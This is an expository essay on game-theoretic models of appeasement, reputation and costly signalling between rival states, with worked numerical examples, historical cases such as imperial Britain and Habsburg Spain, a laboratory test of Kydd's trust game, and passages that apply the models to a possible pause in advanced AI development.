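A common argument against appeasement is that others are watching, so every concession invites the next challenge. Economists formalized it with a chain store that threatens a price war against any competitor that enters one of its markets. In 1978 Reinhard Selten showed that the threat is empty if everyone knows the store would lose money by carrying it out. In the last market the store has no later competitors to deter, so it gives in, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier market, back to the first. In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that the threat can work if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. A store that dislikes price wars will then fight the early ones to protect its reputation, because giving in once would show competitors that it would rather not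 fight.

Treisman accepts this logic but adds that fighting uses up the means to fight again. In his model, a defender faces challenger A and then challenger B. Each challenger can give the defender what is at stake, such as a tax or a disputed right, or refuse. If it refuses, the defender must fight or concede. A strong defender that fights wins the stake and a weak one gets nothing, but only the defender knows whether it is strong.

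Suppose that each side loses 10 by fighting, that challengers A and B both think the defender is 80 per cent likely to be strong, and that a fight with A would halve what a strong defender could take from B. If the stake is 15, a strong defender that has fought A could take only 7.5 from B and would lose 10 by fighting, so it would not fight. B knows this and attacks. If the defender has instead conceded to A, a strong defender would still fight B, because it would take 15 and lose 10. B then faces an 80 per cent chance of losing 25, or 20 on average, so it prefers to yield and lose 15.

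| | Stake of 15 | Stake of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| B's loss if it yields | 15 | 30 |
| B's average loss if it attacks after the defender conceded to A | 20 | 32 |
| B's average loss if it attacks after the defender fought A | 0 | 25 at most |

In both columns, conceding to A deters B and fighting A does not. If the fight did not weaken the defender, a policy of always fighting A would deter B at both stakes.

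Treisman argues that one concession need not invite the next. When even a strong defender would concede to one challenger to save its strength, another challenger learns nothing about the defender's resolve from the concession. For a similar reason, he argues, if the United States gave way to a nuclear-armed North Korea, other countries would learn little about whether it would fight a state without nuclear weapons. Machiavelli qualified the warning against yielding to threats cited in the previous section. In his next paragraph, he wrote that it applied to a ruler with only one enemy. He thought a ruler with several would be wiser to hand some possessions to one of them.

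Treisman works out exactly when each policy can succeed. Let s be the stake, k the cost of a fight, p the chance that the defender is strong, and a the factor by which a fight with A reduces what a strong defender could take from B. In a deterrence equilibrium, even a weak defender would fight A for the sake of its reputation, and this deters a challenge. It can exist only if

ak ≤ s ≤ akp/(a − p).

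Below this range, even a strong defender would be too worn down to fight B. Above it, B has so much to gain that it would rather take its chances against a weakened defender. In an appeasement equilibrium, both strong and weak defenders concede to A, and B then yields. It can exist only if

k ≤ s ≤ the smaller of 2ak and kp/(1 − p).

In the example, k is 10, p is 0.8 and a is 2. No stake supports a deterrence equilibrium, because it would have to be at least 20 and at most about 13. Appeasement works for any stake from 10 to 40. Deterrence fails for the same reason whenever a is greater than 2p. If fighting is less exhausting than that, deterrence can work for a middle range of stakes. Only appeasement works for stakes somewhat below that range and, unless a is very small, for stakes somewhat above it.

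Treisman also considers a defender that can choose how much to demand from each challenger. If fighting would hurt the defender enough, every equilibrium involves appeasement. Such a defender should demand less from challengers that have less to lose from a fight. The more warlike it expects challenger B to be, the stronger its reason to concede to challenger A, even though a dangerous B might seem to make a reputation for toughness more valuable.

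Conceding makes no sense if A means to destroy the defender all at once, or if beating A would gain the defender more resources than the fight used up. The defender also needs a fairly good initial reputation, because an appeasement equilibrium requires p to be above one half. For many stakes both equilibria are possible, and the players' beliefs about each other determine which one occurs. Treisman admits that models of this kind can therefore rationalise most behaviour after the fact.

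### Imperial Britain and Habsburg Spain

Treisman's example of successful appeasement is Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland took Venezuela's side in a border dispute with British Guiana and threatened to resist any British occupation of the land. In 1898–99 the United States threatened to abandon a treaty with Britain and build a canal across Central America. In 1902 Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry to settle a dispute over the Alaska–Canada border. Britain gave way each time, though Lord Salisbury had wanted a tougher line on Venezuela and the *Saturday Review* warned that surrender would only bring further demands.

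Britain had more dangerous rivals. The combined battle fleets of France and Russia, which were allies, were almost as large as the Royal Navy's, and the Boer War later drew 300,000 British troops to South Africa. Britain's retreat over Venezuela did not embolden France. When a French expedition met British forces at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and the French backed down.

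Part of this story has a simpler explanation. Levine and Ohanian regard the United States as a sincere challenger that wanted to dominate the Americas but did not want India or the rest of Britain's empire. If so, Britain's concessions satisfied Washington because American aims were limited, much as in Powell's model. Treisman's model still helps explain why France was not emboldened.

Spain provides the opposite example. Early in the seventeenth century the Duke of Lerma, Philip III's chief minister, made peace with England, a truce with the Dutch and a marriage alliance with France. The ministers who replaced him from 1618 and later served Philip IV cared most about Spain's reputation. The president of the finance council said in 1625 that the lack of money was serious but preserving reputation mattered more. Spain sent troops to Bohemia, resumed its war with the Dutch, intervened in a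 disputed succession at Mantua in Italy, and fought England and France.

The campaign in Italy used up money that Spain needed against the Dutch, and a reputation for fighting was not enough to deter them. Funding for Spanish forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628, took towns in the Rhineland and Brabant in 1629, and occupied Pernambuco in Brazil in 1630. The Spanish government's efforts to raise more money at home helped provoke revolts in Catalonia and Portugal in 1640.

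Drought, plague and economic depression also weakened Spain. Treisman uses both histories to illustrate his model, not to test it. The Spanish case is still good evidence for his central assumption, because the fall in funding and the Dutch attacks that followed show that one war reduced Spain's ability to deter another opponent.

### Concessions that shift the balance of power

In Treisman's model, a defender that concedes to A loses the stake but does not make A more dangerous. Britain's concessions to the United States came close to this case, since they did not strengthen France or Russia. Fearon studies concessions of things that are themselves a source of power. In his model, two states that know each other's aims divide territory between them, and the more a state holds, the more likely it is to win a war. In each period, one state demands a division, and the other accepts it or fights.

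Concessions still come in a series, because the threatened state will not go to war over a small enough slice. Fearon compares two versions of the simplest case. If the territory has no effect on military power, the demanding state gains one slice and no more. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, each slice makes the next demand harder to resist, and the demands continue until the threatened state has nothing left. The threatened state foresees this and accepts only smaller losses. If it values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, the slices are only a tenth as large as the single slice in the other version.

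The weaker state fares better when territory has less effect on the odds of victory, because concessions then tend to lead to a stable and roughly equal division. When small gains in territory greatly improve the odds, the larger state eventually absorbs all or nearly all of the smaller one.

In Fearon's model, war can break out when a small concession would cause a sudden jump in the rival's military power. His example is strategic ground such as the Golan Heights. Both sides might be better off if the state demanding the ground could credibly promise not to exploit it, but nothing would hold it to that promise. If that state is dissatisfied enough to fight for a better division, the other may choose war over conceding anything. Better information about the rival's present intentions would not solve this problem, because the rival's demands may grow with its power.

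The earlier arithmetic shows how much difference a shift in power makes. Suppose that the concession still costs 10 and war now still costs 40, but that the concession also strengthens the rival, so that a later war would cost 100 instead of 60. Conceding is now better only when

10 + 100(1 − q) < 40,

which means that q must be more than 0.7. A government that is 60 per cent confident that its rival's aims are limited should concede in the original case and refuse in this one, although its opinion of the rival is the same in both.

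A state that makes a harmless concession, such as recognising a claim with little military value, can refuse the next demand from much the same position. If the concession alters the balance of power, the state will be in a weaker position when it has to refuse the next demand.

None of these models deals with AI, so applying them to it requires inference. If one country slowed its development of advanced AI while its rival carried on, it would probably be making a concession that alters the balance of power. Advanced AI is useful for weapons, intelligence work, economic growth and developing better AI, so the rival would be in a stronger position to make demands later. If the rival could gain a decisive advantage during the slowdown, the concession would be more like giving up the Golan Heights than a small slice of ordinary territory, and the country would need to be very confident that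 its rival's aims were limited. A slowdown would alter the balance much less if both countries observed it, or if it ended before the rival could gain much ground.

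## How a costly signal separates a safe rival from a dangerous one

A government that trusts its rival too little to hold back may still be able to change how much the two trust each other, but only by acting in a way that reveals what it wants. Words rarely do this, because a greedy state can offer the same assurances as a security-seeking one. Many actions fail for the same reason, including Hitler's respect for the naval agreement.

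A costly signal is an action that would hurt a greedy state more than a security-seeking one, so a state that takes it reveals something about its intentions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that the signal need not hurt an honest sender at all, as long as it would hurt a dishonest one enough. Military restraint rarely meets this condition, since it usually leaves the honest sender vulnerable too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when restraint can still serve as a signal, and developed the argument in a 2005 book.

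### Two rounds, two types of state

In Kydd's game, two states play two rounds. Each is either security-seeking or greedy, and knows its own type but not its rival's. In each round, both choose simultaneously whether to hold back or compete. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises how much it trusts the other before choosing again.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the game these payoffs.

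| | Security-seeking state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It competes and its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back and its rival competes | −1 | −1 |

The table gives the payoffs for the second round. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by a factor α, so if α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second. Both types lose the same amount if a rival exploits their restraint.

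In a single encounter, these payoffs would make L and G both 1, as in the earlier low-stakes case, so a security-seeking state should hold back only if t is at least 0.5. The same rule applies in the second round, using whatever trust the state has by then. A greedy state always competes in the second round, because no round follows. In the first round, though, it may hold back to win the confidence of a rival it means to exploit afterwards.

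### When greedy states imitate

Play in the first round depends on t and α. The game has four main equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which neither state could do better by changing only its own choices.

When trust is at least 0.5 and the first round matters relatively little, both types hold back at first. For example, when t = 0.6 and α = 0.5, a greedy state that holds back gets 0.5 in the first round instead of the 1 it could have had by exploiting its rival. But it has a 60 per cent chance of facing a security-seeking rival that will hold back again, and exploiting that rival is worth 2. The average gain of 1.2 exceeds the 0.5 it gave up. The security-seeking state learns nothing from the first round, since every rival would have behaved the same way. It holds back again because its initial trust was high enough, and 40 per cent of the time its rival exploits it.

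When trust is below 0.5 and the first round matters a lot, both types compete in both rounds. A security-seeking state would like to reveal its type, but cooperating in the first round is too dangerous. Offensive realists, who believe that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst, expect something like this outcome almost everywhere.

When trust is below 0.5 and the first round matters little, greedy states imitate security-seeking ones some of the time. Suppose trust (t) is 0.2 and the first round's weight (α) is 0.3. In equilibrium, every security-seeking state holds back in the first round, and so does one greedy state in eight. Out of 100 rivals, 20 security-seeking states and 10 greedy ones hold back, so a state that sees its rival hold back raises its trust from 0.2 to about 0.67. If both states held back, a security-seeking state does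 so again three times in four. If it always did, every greedy state would hold back in the first round too, and that move would no longer help distinguish the two types.

In the remaining equilibrium, security-seeking states hold back in the first round and greedy states compete, so a state's first move fully reveals its type. When trust is low, this equilibrium exists only if the first-round stakes are neither too small nor too large.

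Yoder and Haynes mention a fifth equilibrium, mutual competition, which is possible at any level of trust. Kydd sets it aside because he finds it unrealistic that security-seeking states with enough trust would settle for it when both could do better.

### The range of stakes that separates the types

To find the stakes at which the first move reveals a state's type, we assume that it does and check whether either type would want to deviate. Under this assumption, each state treats a rival that held back as security-seeking and one that competed as greedy. Two security-seeking states that both held back do so again in the second round. All other pairs end up competing, unless a greedy state imitated a security-seeking one by holding back in the first round.

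A greedy state that competes in the first round gets 2α if its rival is security-seeking and nothing if its rival is greedy, or 2αt on average. Competing also reveals its type, so it gets nothing in the second round. If it imitates, it gets α from a security-seeking rival and loses α to a greedy one. In the second round it then exploits the security-seeking rival it has fooled, which is worth 2t on average. It declines to imitate when

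2αt ≥ αt − α(1 − t) + 2t,

which simplifies to

α ≥ 2t.

A greedy state that imitates a security-seeking one loses α in the first round, whichever type it meets. It gets α instead of 2α against a security-seeking rival, and −α instead of 0 against a greedy one. The condition requires this loss to be at least as large as the expected prize from exploiting a deceived rival later.

A security-seeking state that holds back gets 2α from a rival of its own type and loses α to a greedy one. It also has a chance t of mutual restraint in the second round, which adds 2t on average. If it competes instead, it gets α from a security-seeking rival, but that rival will take it for a greedy state and compete in the second round. It accepts the risk of holding back when

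2αt − α(1 − t) + 2t ≥ αt,

which simplifies, for t below 0.5, to

α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

Above this limit, the danger in the first round outweighs the benefit of finding a partner. If t is 0.5 or more, there is no upper limit, because a security-seeking state would hold back even without a second round.

| Trust, t | Smallest first round that deters imitation | Largest first round a security-seeking state will risk |
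|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

When trust, t, is 0.4, the first round can matter anywhere from slightly less than the second to four times as much. When t is 0.1, the first round has to matter between a fifth and a quarter as much as the second. The range never vanishes, but at very low trust it is so narrow that a government would need remarkable luck to fall within it.

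The two conditions also explain why the range behaves this way. Both types expect the same second-round benefit from holding back, 2t, though the security-seeking state hopes for mutual restraint and the greedy one hopes for a rival it can exploit. In the first round, holding back lowers a greedy state's payoff by α but a security-seeking state's by only α(1 − 2t) on average, since the latter prefers to reciprocate when its rival is also security-seeking. Because of that difference, there can be a step that only the security-seeking state will take. But as t falls, both types expect to meet a greedy rival nearly every time, and restraint against a greedy rival lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount, so the difference between them shrinks.

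Expecting a second round can make restraint worthwhile for states that would otherwise compete. If the two rounds matter equally (α = 1), the first move separates the types for any t from 0.25 to 0.5. A security-seeking state with t = 0.3 should compete in a single encounter but, in the two-round game, hold back first and see what its rival does.

Holding back reveals a greedy rival but does not make it less greedy, so the state that holds back may still lose. With t = 0.1 and α = 0.22, a security-seeking state that holds back has a 90% chance of meeting a greedy rival and losing 0.22. In the other 10% of cases, it gets 0.44 in the first round and 2 in the second. Its average payoff is about 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for competing, so holding back is the better choice even though it will probably fail.

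### The case for starting small

Kydd's central result is that security-seeking states can reassure each other if they are more willing than greedy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual restraint. In the book he concludes that they can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they choose the right signals. If trust is low, they should begin with a less important step. Offensive realists disagree, arguing that any step safe enough for a frightened state to take would sacrifice so little that a greedy state could imitate it. On Kydd's assumptions, there is always some step that is safe enough for a security-seeking state to take but that a greedy state would not imitate.

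The step has to be small, but if it is too small, a greedy state would gladly make it too. With t = 0.2, a gesture worth 0.1 of the later stakes is well below the 0.4 needed to deter imitation. States that want to build trust therefore have to risk something a greedy rival would want to seize, and Kydd's conclusion doesn't support purely symbolic gestures.

His main illustration is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, whose government reduced its military hold on Europe in ways that an expansionist government would have resisted. In the model's terms, the West could trust Gorbachev more because he had given up means of exploiting it. The case shows that a state can reassure even a rival that has distrusted it for decades. It is less useful for testing the model's arithmetic, because nobody can measure how much the West trusted the Soviet Union in 1985 or what fraction of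 the total stakes each Soviet step carried.

Similar reasoning applies outside relations between two states. Kydd (2000) shows in *Overcoming Mistrust* that small early gestures can build trust in a group, where each member is tempted to let the others bear the burden of cooperating. Hua and Watson (2022) study the same idea in business relationships. In their model, a principal sets the size of a project in each period, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. The principal does not know how much the agent would gain by betrayal, which could be any amount within a continuous range.

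If a rival can be only one of two types, safe or dangerous, one well-chosen step is enough, and the states can go straight to full cooperation. If greed comes in many degrees, a rival that passes a small test has shown only that it would not betray its partner for a small gain. A moderately greedy rival might honour a limit on short-range missiles but cheat on a more important one. The partners then have reason to raise the stakes gradually, so that each stage tests for a weaker form of greed while limiting the damage from a betrayal.

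Governments are also unlikely to know enough to choose the right step. A first round with α = 0.22 separates the types only if trust, t, is between about 0.09 and 0.11. If trust is slightly higher, some or all greedy states will imitate security-seeking states, and if it is slightly lower, security-seeking states will refuse the risk. Both sides have to judge the step correctly, since each must be willing to take it. A first round as important as the second works over a much wider range of trust, from 0.25 to 0.5. In laboratory tests of the game, Yoder and Haynes found that low trust was a much greater obstacle than Kydd's conclusion suggests.

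### What the model takes for granted

Kydd's guarantee that a suitable step exists depends on states being able to divide the stakes as finely as they like. Troops and missiles can be divided fairly well. A state with 1,000 missiles can dismantle 50, see what happens, and then dismantle more. Other stakes are harder to divide. Half of a strategic hill may give an army most of the benefit of the whole, and a state with only one nuclear weapon cannot start by giving up a tenth of it. If t is 0.2 and the only available steps are worth 0.1 and 1 times the later stakes, greedy states will imitate the smaller step and security-seeking states will refuse the larger one.

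The first round also has to be a scaled-down version of the second. In the model, a greedy state cares about exploiting its rival in the same proportion each time. In practice, the later prize may be of a different kind, and then even perfect divisibility might not help. Suppose t is again 0.2, but exploiting a rival in the second round is worth 5 to a greedy state instead of 2. Imitation now brings an average later gain of 5t, so α has to be at least 1 to deter it. A security-seeking state still accepts no more than 0.67, because the greedy state's larger prize doesn't make the security-seeking state's first step any safer, so no first step of any size will separate the two.

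Each state must also see its rival's move correctly. If each misread the other's restraint as competition one time in ten, two security-seeking states that held back would both read each other correctly only 81 per cent of the time. In most of the other cases, one would feel cheated and compete in the second round while the other still trusted it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that such misreadings can set off spirals when encounters repeat.

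Most models assume that a state knows which of its actions a rival will regard as cooperative. In *Offsetting Uncertainty*, Haynes and Yoder study issues where that depends on what the rival wants. They find that uncertainty on both sides can make honest signals easier to send. A greedy state that doesn't know what would please its rival has a harder time faking cooperation, so it has more reason to act on its own preferences. This finding is encouraging where states might value quite different things, but less relevant to basic military restraint, which nearly every rival would welcome.

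In Kydd's game, a state that seeks security in the first round still does in the second, but real governments change leaders and face new circumstances. Yoder notes that a rising state may cooperate while it is weak because stronger states constrain it, then behave differently once those constraints weaken, even if it never lied about its intentions. A large enough prize can also make a satisfied state greedy, so passing a test when there is little to gain reveals less about how a state will behave when there is much to gain.

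Finally, a state that is exploited in the first round has to be able to compete on equal terms in the second, as it can in the game, where it loses only α. But losses often carry over, as they did for Britain and France after they gave up Czechoslovakia's army and fortifications. Suppose t is 0.2 and exploitation in the first round would leave a state 0.5 worse off in the second, however small the step was. The chance of this harm is 80 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.4, which cancels the whole expected benefit of finding a partner (2t, or 0.4). A security-seeking state would then refuse to take any first step.

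### Can restraint in AI come in small steps?

Kydd's model predates the competition over advanced AI, so applying it there requires inference. Some forms of AI restraint look easy to divide into small steps. Two governments could limit the computing power used in their largest training runs, pause one kind of research for a month, or open a single data centre to inspectors. If each month of development brought roughly the same increase in power, a one-month pause would resemble a longer one on a smaller scale. A government could see whether its rival kept to the pause, and would fall perhaps a month behind if the rival did not. Under these conditions, the advice to start small fits AI about as well as it fits missiles.

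The fit is much worse if the advantage comes suddenly. AI systems might reach a level at which they greatly speed up the development of their successors, so whoever got there first would soon pull far ahead. Most of what the two sides were competing for would then depend on a short period around that point. A greedy state would give up little by holding back well before then, because it could take part in every pause and still be ready to race when the time came. Holding back during the critical period would put most of the total stakes at risk, which a security-seeking state with little trust could not accept. Few or no available steps would be both large enough to reveal a state's intentions and small enough for a security-seeking state to take.

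A sudden advantage would also make the model's other assumptions less plausible. A decisive advantage would be worth far more than anything a state could gain by cheating on an early, limited pause, so a greedy state would be tempted to imitate a safe one at first and exploit its rival later, much as in the example where exploitation was worth 5. And if a state's rival gained such an advantage in the first round, the state could not compete on equal terms in the second.

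Splitting a pause into shorter ones does not fully solve this problem. Two governments could replace a year-long pause with twelve one-month pauses, and each could stop pausing if the other cheated. That would help if no single month could decide the outcome. But if one month could, the pause covering it would be as dangerous as the year-long pause, and perhaps nobody would know in advance which month it was.

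If governments disagreed about when the jump would come, their signals would be harder to read. A government that expected it within months would see a pause as an enormous risk, while one that expected it in ten years, or never, would see almost no risk in pausing. A greedy state of the second kind would readily agree to pause. The first government might then conclude that its rival had accepted a great danger for the sake of mutual restraint, when the rival thought it had given up nothing. A government would need to know what its rival expects from AI, and so how much the rival thought it was risking, before it could learn much from the rival's pause.

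## Why reassuring moves are often disbelieved

In Kydd's model, two security-seeking states can always find a step that will reassure them, however little they trust each other at first. Offensive realists such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer give several reasons to doubt that real states can do this. Critics have at least partly answered most of these reasons, though their answers are stronger when the stakes are modest.

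### Safe signals and cheap signals

Montgomery argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to show that its motives are benign. If attackers have the advantage, a state that buys only defensive arms shows good faith but protects itself badly. If defenders have the advantage, greedy states buy defensive arms too, so buying them does not show good faith. He finds that a state can reveal its motives safely only when others can tell offensive arms from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage.

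Other friendly gestures have similar drawbacks, according to Yoder. A state that cuts its army exposes itself to third parties as well as to the rival it wants to reassure. An arms control treaty with equal terms reveals little about a state's intentions, because a greedy state might sign it too. To be informative, the treaty has to favour the other side. Supporting international institutions costs money, and even a friendly state would rather let others pay. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain upheld an open trading system, and the British struggled to tell whether the Americans shared their aims or were only saving money.

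Yoder thinks threats are easier to make believable than reassurances. A leader who publicly promises to fight, and means it, faces no penalty, because voters punish only those who back down. A leader who breaks a promise of restraint has less to fear, since voters tend to be harder on concessions than on shows of strength. In the experiments he cites, the public punished broken assurances less than abandoned threats, or not at all.

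Kydd answers the general objection by arguing that a step of the right size will still distinguish greedy states from others, because it means giving up an opportunity that only a greedy state would want. A government still has to find that step, which is hardest when trust is low.

### Intentions that are hidden and can change

Even a well-chosen signal may not show what a rival plans to do. Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's behaviour nor its domestic character is a reliable guide. His International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, gives the reasons. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Shared ideology does not guarantee peace, since imperial Germany, which Rosato describes as liberal, fought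 four other liberal great powers in the First World War. Governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 failed to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state's past conduct is useful evidence only if its leaders, goals and circumstances have stayed the same.

In a later book, Rosato examines pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He concludes that they still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. The Cold War case counts against the view that Gorbachev's concessions removed all doubt in Washington.

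But restraint requires only that trust be at least L/(L + G), which is 0.5 when L and G are equal. Suppose that a government's trust is 0.3 and that its rival makes a gesture which 80 per cent of security-seeking states would make, but only 30 per cent of greedy ones. Trust should rise to about 0.53, which gives the government reason to hold back even though it is still very unsure about its rival. Yoder and Haynes make a related point against offensive realism, which assumes that states are rational. They argue that a rational state cannot ignore informative evidence, so it cannot simply assume the worst.

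Rosato considers future intentions a much bigger problem than present ones. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may change their minds after a shift in power or a technical breakthrough. Suppose a government is 95 per cent sure that its rival is security-seeking today, but sees a 20 per cent chance that such a rival will turn greedy before their agreement matters most. It can then be only 76 per cent sure (0.95 × 0.8) that the rival will still be security-seeking at that point. This meets a threshold of 50 per cent but not one of 90 per cent. With the higher threshold, even certainty that the rival is security-seeking today would not be enough if the chance of a change were above 10 per cent.

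The objection is strongest when L is large and a state cannot reverse its restraint in time. A state that can quickly resume competing needs to trust its rival only for as long as that takes. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) leaves much less room for such differences, finding that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete.

### Good behaviour from a rising state

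A change of intentions is especially hard to foresee when a rival is growing stronger. Stronger states constrain it while it is weak, and Yoder adds that a greedy state also has reason to behave well then, because others would try to stop its rise if it revealed its aims early. In the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. China's cooperation therefore did little to reassure them, and the United States hedged against its rise.

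A greedy state that is growing stronger can gain more by behaving well until it is strong enough to take what it wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a state can seize territory now worth 2 to it. Its rival would then contain it, so it could gain only 3 more later. If it behaves well instead, its rival will leave it alone, and it will be strong enough to gain 6 later. Acting now is worth 5 in total and waiting is worth 6, so the state waits and looks just like one with no such ambitions.

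The declining rival could contain the rising state to a limited degree, whatever the rising state does. If that reduced the later gain from 6 to 4.5, a greedy state would do better to act now, so continued good behaviour would be a sign of benign aims. Yoder (2019) analyses this strategy in *Hedging for Better Bets* and finds that it can make cooperation informative enough to dissuade the declining state from starting a preventive war, even during large shifts in power.

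Alternatively, the rival could make early aggression more tempting by withdrawing from a region. If this raised the value of the territory there to a greedy state from 2 to 4, acting now would be worth 7 and waiting 6. In *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019), a declining state withdraws in this way to learn about a rising one. A greedy rising state tries to change the regional order, so one that leaves the order alone earns some trust.

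Limited containment also hurts harmless states, and a frightened one might respond by arming, which would look like greed. Withdrawal gives a greedy state a real gain and may abandon allies in the region. Yoder also cautions that when power shifts a lot, often no signal fully separates greedy states from harmless ones, so states with compatible aims may still compete short of war. His models counter the claim that a rising state can never reassure anyone, but they allow only incomplete reassurance.

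Rivals can also disagree about what a move means. China might want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, its military value, its shipping routes or its place in Chinese national identity. Some of these motives worry the United States much more than others, and if China had wide ambitions, it would have reason to stress the least worrying ones. Hostile behaviour can be equally misleading. The United States quarrelled with Britain in the Western Hemisphere, but the two countries' aims elsewhere turned out to be largely compatible.

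Haynes and Yoder find that uncertainty on both sides can encourage honest signals, which gives some reason for optimism. They illustrate this with the split between China and the Soviet Union, which began as allies. Their argument is less helpful once a greedy state has worked out what its rival wants to see.

### What governments can learn from words

Governments may achieve little by trying to explain actions that are hard to interpret, as *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) shows. In the paper's model, two states are unsure whether military technology favours offence or defence. Each would gain by exploiting a rival that held back if it favours offence, but would prefer mutual restraint if it favours defence. Each state makes its own estimate, which may be slightly wrong, and does not know the other's.

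Suppose an estimate above zero points to defence and one below zero to offence. Each state thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 of its own. Let L be 3 and G be 1, so a state holds back only if it is at least 75 per cent confident that its rival will too.

A state with an estimate below −1 is certain that offence has the advantage, so it competes. A state with an estimate of −0.6 thinks its rival's estimate could be anywhere from −1.6 to 0.4, which leaves a 30 per cent chance that it is below −1 and the rival will compete. The state can be at most 70 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint, so it competes too, as does every other state with an estimate below −0.5. A state with an estimate of −0.1 then has a 30 per cent chance of facing a rival below −0.5, so it also competes. Each repetition of the argument raises the cut-off by another 0.5, without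 end. Two states with estimates of 10 would both compete, even though each would be certain that defence had the advantage and certain that the other was certain of it too.

Acharya and Ramsay prove that mutual competition is the only equilibrium in a class of such games. In the version above, the result requires L to be larger than G. Few governments would follow the reasoning through twenty steps, and Acharya and Ramsay treat it as a metaphor for leaders' deep fears about how others see them.

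They then let the states talk before acting, where talking does not itself affect payoffs. If only one state may speak and it has a limited number of possible messages, talking changes nothing. If both may speak and each can choose between two messages, they still never cooperate under some conditions. As with other assurances, a state that expects to exploit its rival can send the same message as a peaceful one. These results do not cover every form of talk. Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2004 that talk can make cooperation more likely in a different game, where each state is unsure of the other's cost of arming.

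Yoder and Haynes object that Acharya and Ramsay's model cannot refute Kydd, because its states can only talk, at no risk to themselves, while Kydd's states reassure each other by taking risks. This seems right, but Acharya and Ramsay do identify a source of mistrust that Kydd leaves out. In their model, states can fail to cooperate even when neither doubts the other's character, because each worries about how the other sees the military situation.

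There is also historical evidence that private statements can be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) begins with an exchange from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany had made no public commitment and moved no troops, but from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. A Russian diplomat later recalled that his government had dropped the idea of war because of Bismarck's warning.

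Trager argues that a threat can be believable even when it is only words, because it can damage the whole relationship between two states. The threatened state may arm, find new allies or strike first. A state that cares little about the issue would rather not provoke this reaction, so one that makes the threat anyway probably cares a great deal. He compares this to hiring for an airline. An applicant with no flying experience has a good reason not to pose as a pilot, because the lie might put him in charge of a plane.

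This mechanism adds much more credibility to warnings than to assurances. A warning may provoke a hostile reaction, whereas an assurance invites a friendly one, which a greedy state would welcome as much as a security-seeking state. A government also cannot safely treat a rival's silence as reassuring. In Trager's model, a state determined to fight sometimes says nothing so that it can catch its opponent unprepared, even though a warning might have led the opponent to give way.

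### A test of Kydd's game with real players

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people respond to costly signals as Kydd expects. They had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game, the computer paired players at random and told each player privately whether he or she was security-seeking or greedy. It also told both players the chance that any player was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

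In the second round, security-seeking players earned $1 each if both players held back, and 67 cents for competing while their partner held back. Greedy players earned 67 cents for mutual restraint and $1 for exploiting a partner's restraint. Players of either type earned 33 cents if both competed and nothing if they held back while their partner competed. First-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by α, the factor described in the previous section, which was set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

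The results broadly matched Kydd's model. Both types cooperated less often in the first round as its stakes rose, but greedy players became less willing at lower stakes than security-seeking players did. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were low (α = 0.2) and nearly 85 per cent when they were high (α = 2). Observers rightly found cooperative moves more convincing at high stakes, but few players were willing to take so large a risk. Security-seeking pairs therefore did best at intermediate stakes, where cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly informative.

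Overall, though, pairs cooperated far less than predicted. The researchers had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so that in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, security-seeking pairs should always have cooperated in the second round. Across all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate for any value of α was just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
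| Security-seeking pairs that both held back in round two, when initial trust was two thirds and α was 1 | 100% | 54% |
| The same, when initial trust was one third and α was 0.8 or 1 | 100% | 20–40% |
| Security-seeking players who competed in round one although holding back was the better choice | 0% | 43% |

The failures at high trust are the most surprising, because with trust at two thirds, security-seeking players should have been willing to hold back in the second round even if they had learned nothing from the first. Excessive caution also lost them money. When trust was two thirds and α was 0.6, holding back in the first round earned an average of 91 cents over the game, compared with 65 cents for competing, given how the other players behaved.

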